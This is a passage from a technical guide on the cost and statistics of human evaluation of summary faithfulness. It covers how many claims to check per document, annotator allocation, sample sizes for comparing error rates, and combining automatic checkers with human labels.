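Part of the gap comes from having three people judge every claim in the Japanese study. Each judgment also took more than four times as long. The annotators read the question and the whole answer, then went through up to ten web pages until they found one that settled the claim, and copied its address and the passage. For 29 percent of the claims in the finished dataset, none of the pages settled it. The rest is due to the hourly rate, which was what a professional annotation company charged and not necessarily what the annotators earned.

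Neither price covers all the work. One excludes collecting the web pages, which a program had already done, and the researchers left out PDF files because long documents would have taken too much time. The 20-cent figure is for a typical clause, when the annotator already knows the story. The first five clauses took almost two minutes each. *FABLES* falls between the two at about $1.65 a claim, not counting the time its annotators had already spent reading the novels.

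For the audit of the 1,000-claim example, labeling 250 claims would cost about $50 at 20 cents per label, $625 at $2.50 per label, or $1,875 at $2.50 per label with three annotators per claim. The $50 figure is realistic only if the annotators don't have to read a new source for every claim.

### How many claims to check in each document

An annotator has to read a source only once, no matter how many claims they then judge. They can rarely skip this reading when the source is long. One freelancer who worked for Krishna and colleagues began by skimming and concluded that it was easier to read the whole document first.

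This favours checking many claims per document. On the other hand, claims from the same summary tend to resemble each other, because some documents are harder to summarize than others. The twentieth claim from one summary therefore adds less information about the overall error rate than the first claim from a new one. Survey statisticians have a standard rule for balancing the two. The best number of claims per document is

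*m* = √((reading cost / claim cost) × (variance within documents / variance between documents)).

The rule comes from minimizing the product of the evaluation's total cost and the variance of its estimated error rate. Checking *m* claims in each of *J* documents costs *J*(*r* + *mc*), where *r* is the cost of reading a document and *c* is the cost of checking a claim. The variance of the estimate is (*B* + *W*/*m*)/*J*, where *B* is the variance between documents and *W* is the variance within them. *J* cancels out of the product, so the *m* given above minimizes it for any number of documents.

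Suppose checking a claim takes 0.7 minutes, as in the story experiment, and the variance within documents is 9 times the variance between them. Then about 16 claims are worth checking against a source that takes 20 minutes to read, such as a story of about 5,000 words, and about 5 against a source that takes 2 minutes, such as a short news article.

The ratio of 9 is an assumption. If 10 percent of claims are wrong overall, it means that the error rates of individual summaries typically differ from that average by about 9.5 points. Evaluators can estimate the ratio from a pilot, and they do not need it to be exact, because the result changes little near the best value. This table shows what 40 hours of work would buy with 20-minute sources and an error rate of 10 percent:

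| Claims per document | Documents | Claims | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 102 | 510 | 1.6 points |
| 16 | 76 | 1,216 | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 43 | 2,150 | 1.6 points |

Checking about 8 to 30 claims per document gives nearly the same precision. Checking only one is wasteful, since the annotators would spend 97 percent of their time reading. Checking 50 yields the most labels but is no more precise than checking 5.

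Many summaries have fewer claims than the rule recommends. The bridge summary has only three, so an annotator who has read the minutes should judge them all. If several systems have summarized the same source, an annotator can read it once and judge all of their summaries. *FABLES* did this with five summaries of each novel.

### Labelling only part of a summary

If a long summary has more claims than the rule recommends, people can label a random selection. Krishna and colleagues tested this by labeling every clause and then hiding some of the labels. With half of the clauses, the ranking of the summaries had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40 percent, roughly as expected, since averaging half as many independent labels would raise it by 41 percent.

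Giving each annotator a different random selection of clauses worked better than giving them all the same one. For the biomedical articles, when annotators judged 30 percent of the clauses or fewer, their scores varied more than ratings of the whole summary did, which removed the main advantage of judging clauses.

The ranking result depended on summaries with many errors. The researchers warned that partial labelling might not work for summaries with very few errors, but did not consider this a problem because the systems of the time made many. The systems they studied date from 2019 to 2022, and their assumption no longer holds for much current material. In the clinical notes graded by Asgari and colleagues, for instance, only 1.47 percent of sentences contained a hallucination.

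If one of a summary's 24 claims is wrong, an annotator who labels a random half of them has an even chance of missing the error. The summary will score 100 percent if the annotator misses it, the same as a summary with no errors, and 92 percent otherwise. The correct score is 96 percent. If 8 of the 24 claims were wrong, the estimated error rate would typically be within about 10 points of the true 33 percent, which is close enough to tell a bad summary from a fair one.

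So partial labelling is no longer a safe way to rank individual summaries or to certify that one is free of errors. It still works for estimating a system's average error rate, because a random sample of claims gives an unbiased estimate whether errors are rare or common. The time saved can be used to label more documents.

### More claims or more annotators

A second annotator for each claim doubles the number of judgments, which could instead have gone to new claims. For an average error rate, new claims are the better purchase. If *S* is the variance between claims, *E* is the variance between annotators judging the same claim, and each claim gets *K* judgments out of a total of *T*, the variance of the average is

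(*KS* + *E*) / *T*.

This is smallest when *K* is 1, even though the formula slightly understates the cost of a second annotator by leaving out their reading of the source.

Experimental results are more mixed, mainly because the experiments measure different things. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models using five sets of human labels, none of them about faithfulness. One model's answers had the same spread as the human answers, and the other's were noisier. The aim was to find the smallest total number of human labels that would let a significance test tell the models apart, and the best way to divide those labels among items. The table shows two of the paper's four measures: accuracy, which compares the most common answers, and total variation, which compares how the answers are split.

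| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

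For accuracy, one or two labels per item were best on four of the five datasets. The fifth had twelve possible answers, so a single label did not reliably match the most common answer. Total variation needed dozens of labels per item, because one label cannot show how opinion is split. Even so, it needed no more labels in total than accuracy did, and usually fewer. That saving may be hard to reproduce in practice, since the simulated models gave as many answers to each item as the human annotators did.

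Other studies also disagree about whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating for each document gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than two ratings for half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible at the same total cost. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which accounts for the same people judging many items, also recommends more annotators per item.

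A faithfulness error rate is closer to accuracy than to total variation. Most claims have a single right answer, although some disputes about inference do not. One annotator per claim is therefore a sensible default, with extra annotators for claims the first marks "unsure".

Evaluators still need two labels on some claims to measure agreement. If the collection is large, a random tenth of the claims is enough for a rough estimate. More annotators also help when the evidence is hard to find. Niwa and colleagues let a "supported" or "refuted" verdict override "not enough information", so one person who found the deciding page could correct two who had missed it. But if all the annotators tend to overlook the same errors, a third or fourth label helps little, and the money is better spent on adjudication.

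### Why rare errors need so many labels

The number of claims needed to compare two systems rises steeply as their error rates get closer. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent claims needed from each system is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist.

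| Error rates to tell apart | Claims per system |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 3% and 2% | about 3,800 |
| 1.5% and 1% | about 7,700 |

Distinguishing a 3 percent error rate from a 2 percent one would cost about $1,500 for both systems at 20 cents a claim, or about $19,000 at $2.50. Most comparisons check far fewer claims. A few hundred are enough to identify a bad system, but too few to tell which of two good systems is better.

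These figures assume that claims are independent, but claims from the same summary are not. With 16 claims per summary and the earlier variance ratio of 9, evaluators need 2.5 times as many claims, or about 9,600 from 600 summaries. If each source takes 20 minutes to read, one annotator would need about 310 hours per system for reading and judging, compared with 45 hours to judge 3,800 claims without any reading.

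Comparing two systems costs less when both summarize the same documents. Annotators read each source only once, and a document that is hard for both systems raises both error rates, so it has less effect on the difference between them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured this second benefit on six machine-translation datasets in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. When people judged different inputs for each system rather than the same ones, the variance of the difference between systems rose by an average of 16 to 181 percent, depending on the dataset.

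### How many automatic scores for each human label

Corrected estimates combine cheap automatic scores for every claim with human labels for some of them. Earlier methods took the proportion of human labels as fixed. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the proportion that gives the most precise estimate for the money. If every claim has the same chance *p* of getting a human label, the best value is

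*p* = √((*c*_G / *c*_H) × *E* / (*V* − *E*)).

Here *c*_G is the cost of an automatic score and *c*_H the cost of a human label. *V* is the variance of the human labels, and *E* is now the checker's mean squared error, the average of (*H* − *G*)² over all claims. If *E* is close to *V* or larger, the best value of *p* is 1, which means having people label every claim and ignoring the checker.

Suppose that 90 percent of claims are faithful, so *V* is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Let the checker's squared error be 0.04, which is what a yes/no checker would have if it were wrong on 4 percent of claims, and let a human label cost as much as 200 automatic scores. Then

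*p* = √((1/200) × 0.04 / 0.05) = 0.063,

so people should label about 6 percent of the claims.

Estimating the error rate with a standard error of one percentage point would require 900 claims if we used human labels alone. The combined method would require automatic scores for about 6,800 claims and human labels for about 430 of them. The scores would cost as much as 34 human labels, so the total cost would equal that of about 466 labels, or 52 percent of the cost of using human labels alone.

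The saving depends heavily on the checker. With the same share of faithful claims and the same cost ratio:

| Checker's squared error | Share of claims for people to label | Cost compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | 28% |
| 0.04 | 6% | 52% |
| 0.08 | 20% | 93% |
| 0.09 or more | 100% | 100% |

An error of 0.04 is optimistic for current checkers. Hobbs and Hinson's decision models passed 89 percent of supported claims and caught 67 percent of unsupported ones. If 10 percent of claims were unsupported, a checker that accurate would be wrong on about 13 percent of all claims, giving a squared error of 0.13. Its yes/no verdicts would therefore be useless in this formula.

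Turning the verdicts into probabilities makes them useful again. At those rates, about 40 percent of the flagged claims and 4 percent of the passed ones would be wrong, so scoring them 0.40 and 0.04 instead of 1 and 0 lowers the squared error to 0.072. People would then label 14 percent of the claims, and the total would be about 85 percent of what human labels alone would cost. Graded scores within each group could lower the error further. Angelopoulos and colleagues also adjusted their automatic scores to match a set of labelled examples before using them.

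The formula has two limits. It assumes an almost unlimited supply of claims, and an evaluator with 1,000 claims cannot score 6,800. It also counts the cost of each human label separately. If people labelled a random 6 percent of claims, a summary with 16 claims would contribute one on average, and the annotator would have to read the whole source to label it. When sources are long, it makes more sense to choose 6 percent of the documents at random and label many claims in each. *G* and *H* are then the automatic and human scores for a document, and their costs and variances are also per document.

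### Labelling the uncertain claims more often

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived an active version. As in the method of Zrnic and Candès, a claim's chance of getting a human label depends on the expected size of the checker's error. Angelopoulos and colleagues added an uncertainty threshold above which people label every claim, and chose the overall share of human labels to suit the costs.

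The 1,000-claim example shows why this can help. Of the doubtful claims, 40 percent were wrong, compared with 2.4 percent of the passed ones. If there were a large supply of claims in the same proportions, the scores matched those two rates, and the cost ratio were 1 to 200, the best single labeling rate would be 12 percent. Labeling at that rate would cost 82 percent as much as using human labels alone. The active version would cost 61 percent as much as human labels alone, with people labeling 26 percent of the doubtful claims and 8 percent of the passed ones.

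The gain disappears if the checker's output doesn't indicate which verdicts are doubtful. It is also harder to achieve with yes/no labels than with numerical ratings, because the error on a yes/no label can only be so large. A checker that is nearly always right leaves few mistakes for human judges to concentrate on.

The best results came from estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, with Gemini 1.5 Flash standing in for the people. Gemini compared each pair of answers ten times to produce the expensive labels, and a smaller model trained to predict its choices produced the cheap scores. For a typical error of 5 points, the active version needed about 40 percent of the budget required with expensive labels alone. The researchers had set its sampling rates using comparisons between other models. Without such data, they had to get expensive labels for all of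 the first 200 examples, and the improvement was smaller.

On attributed question answering, an older entailment model supplied the automatic scores. Combining these with human labels worked better than using human labels alone, but the active version did little better than labelling at a single rate, because the model's uncertainty varied little between answers. Much larger savings would have been possible if the researchers had known the size of each error in advance, but that knowledge would have made the human labels unnecessary.

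The researchers also tested ratings of whether a source supports a summary, using the multilingual dataset Seahorse. The gains were small for both versions, even when the active one had perfect information about the checker's errors, because the checker was not good enough. The checker was an older model, so a current one might do better.

None of these comparisons included stratified sampling, which often did better than active methods in the tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues. Stratified sampling is also easier, and it may give some of the same advantage.

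### A limit on what automatic judges can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if an automatic judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. They also found that the savings were smaller in practice.

The limit applies when the checker misjudges at least as many claims as the summarizer gets wrong. Suppose each is wrong on 10 percent of claims. In the best case, the checker catches every error and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 20 claims out of 100, of which 10 are actually wrong, and the corrected estimate needs 44 percent fewer human labels. If half of the checker's mistakes are missed errors instead, the reduction is only 20 percent.

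A checker that is wrong on 4 percent of claims is more accurate than a summarizer that is wrong on 10 percent, so it can exceed the limit. Exceeding it gets harder as summarizers improve, and for the clinical notes a checker would have to be right on more than 98.5 percent of sentences.

The limit applies when people label a random sample. Uneven sampling can save more labels if nearly all the checker's mistakes are among the claims it flags. In the best case above, people would only need to label the flagged claims, but the evaluators would still need an audit to confirm that the claims the checker passed contained no errors.

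### Measuring the saving in advance

The saving depends on the checker and the systems, so evaluators should measure it in a pilot before relying on it. Gao and colleagues proposed a simple measure in August 2026 for comparing two systems. For each input, take the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is approximately the square of the correlation between these differences:

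saving = Corr(*H*₁ − *H*₂, *G*₁ − *G*₂)².

A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the number of human labels needed by about half, 0.5 by a quarter, and 0.3 by only 9 percent. Averaging this reduction over all pairs of systems gives the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A checker can have a low ratio even if its scores correlate well with the human scores for each system. This happens when it mainly detects which documents are hard for every system, because that shared difficulty cancels out when systems are compared.

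The same experiments show the danger of using automatic scores alone. For one LLM-based metric on a 100-point scale, 95 percent confidence intervals calculated without human labels were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. After correction with human labels, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than intervals calculated from human labels alone.

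With few human labels, the usual significance test for a corrected difference can produce too many false positives, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. This test repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences and checks how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. All their data came from machine translation, so the ratio still needs testing on faithfulness labels.

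### What $3,000 would buy

Suppose evaluators have $3,000 to compare two systems that summarize the same 20-minute stories. At $20 an hour, this pays for 150 hours of annotators' time. The evaluators reserve 15 of those hours for testing annotators and collecting second labels.

Because evaluators now read each story once for two summaries, the best number of claims to judge falls from 16 to about 11 per summary. Reading a story takes 20 minutes and judging the claims from both summaries takes about 15, so 135 hours cover 228 stories and about 2,500 claims from each system. If the variance ratio is the same as before and errors in the two summaries of a story are unrelated, the evaluators would have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 4 percent from one of 6.5 percent.

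If the saving ratio in a pilot were 0.3 and the evaluators had plenty of other stories for the checker to score, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would fall from about 2.5 to 2.1 points. To detect a one-point difference with human labels alone, they would need to label about six times as many stories.
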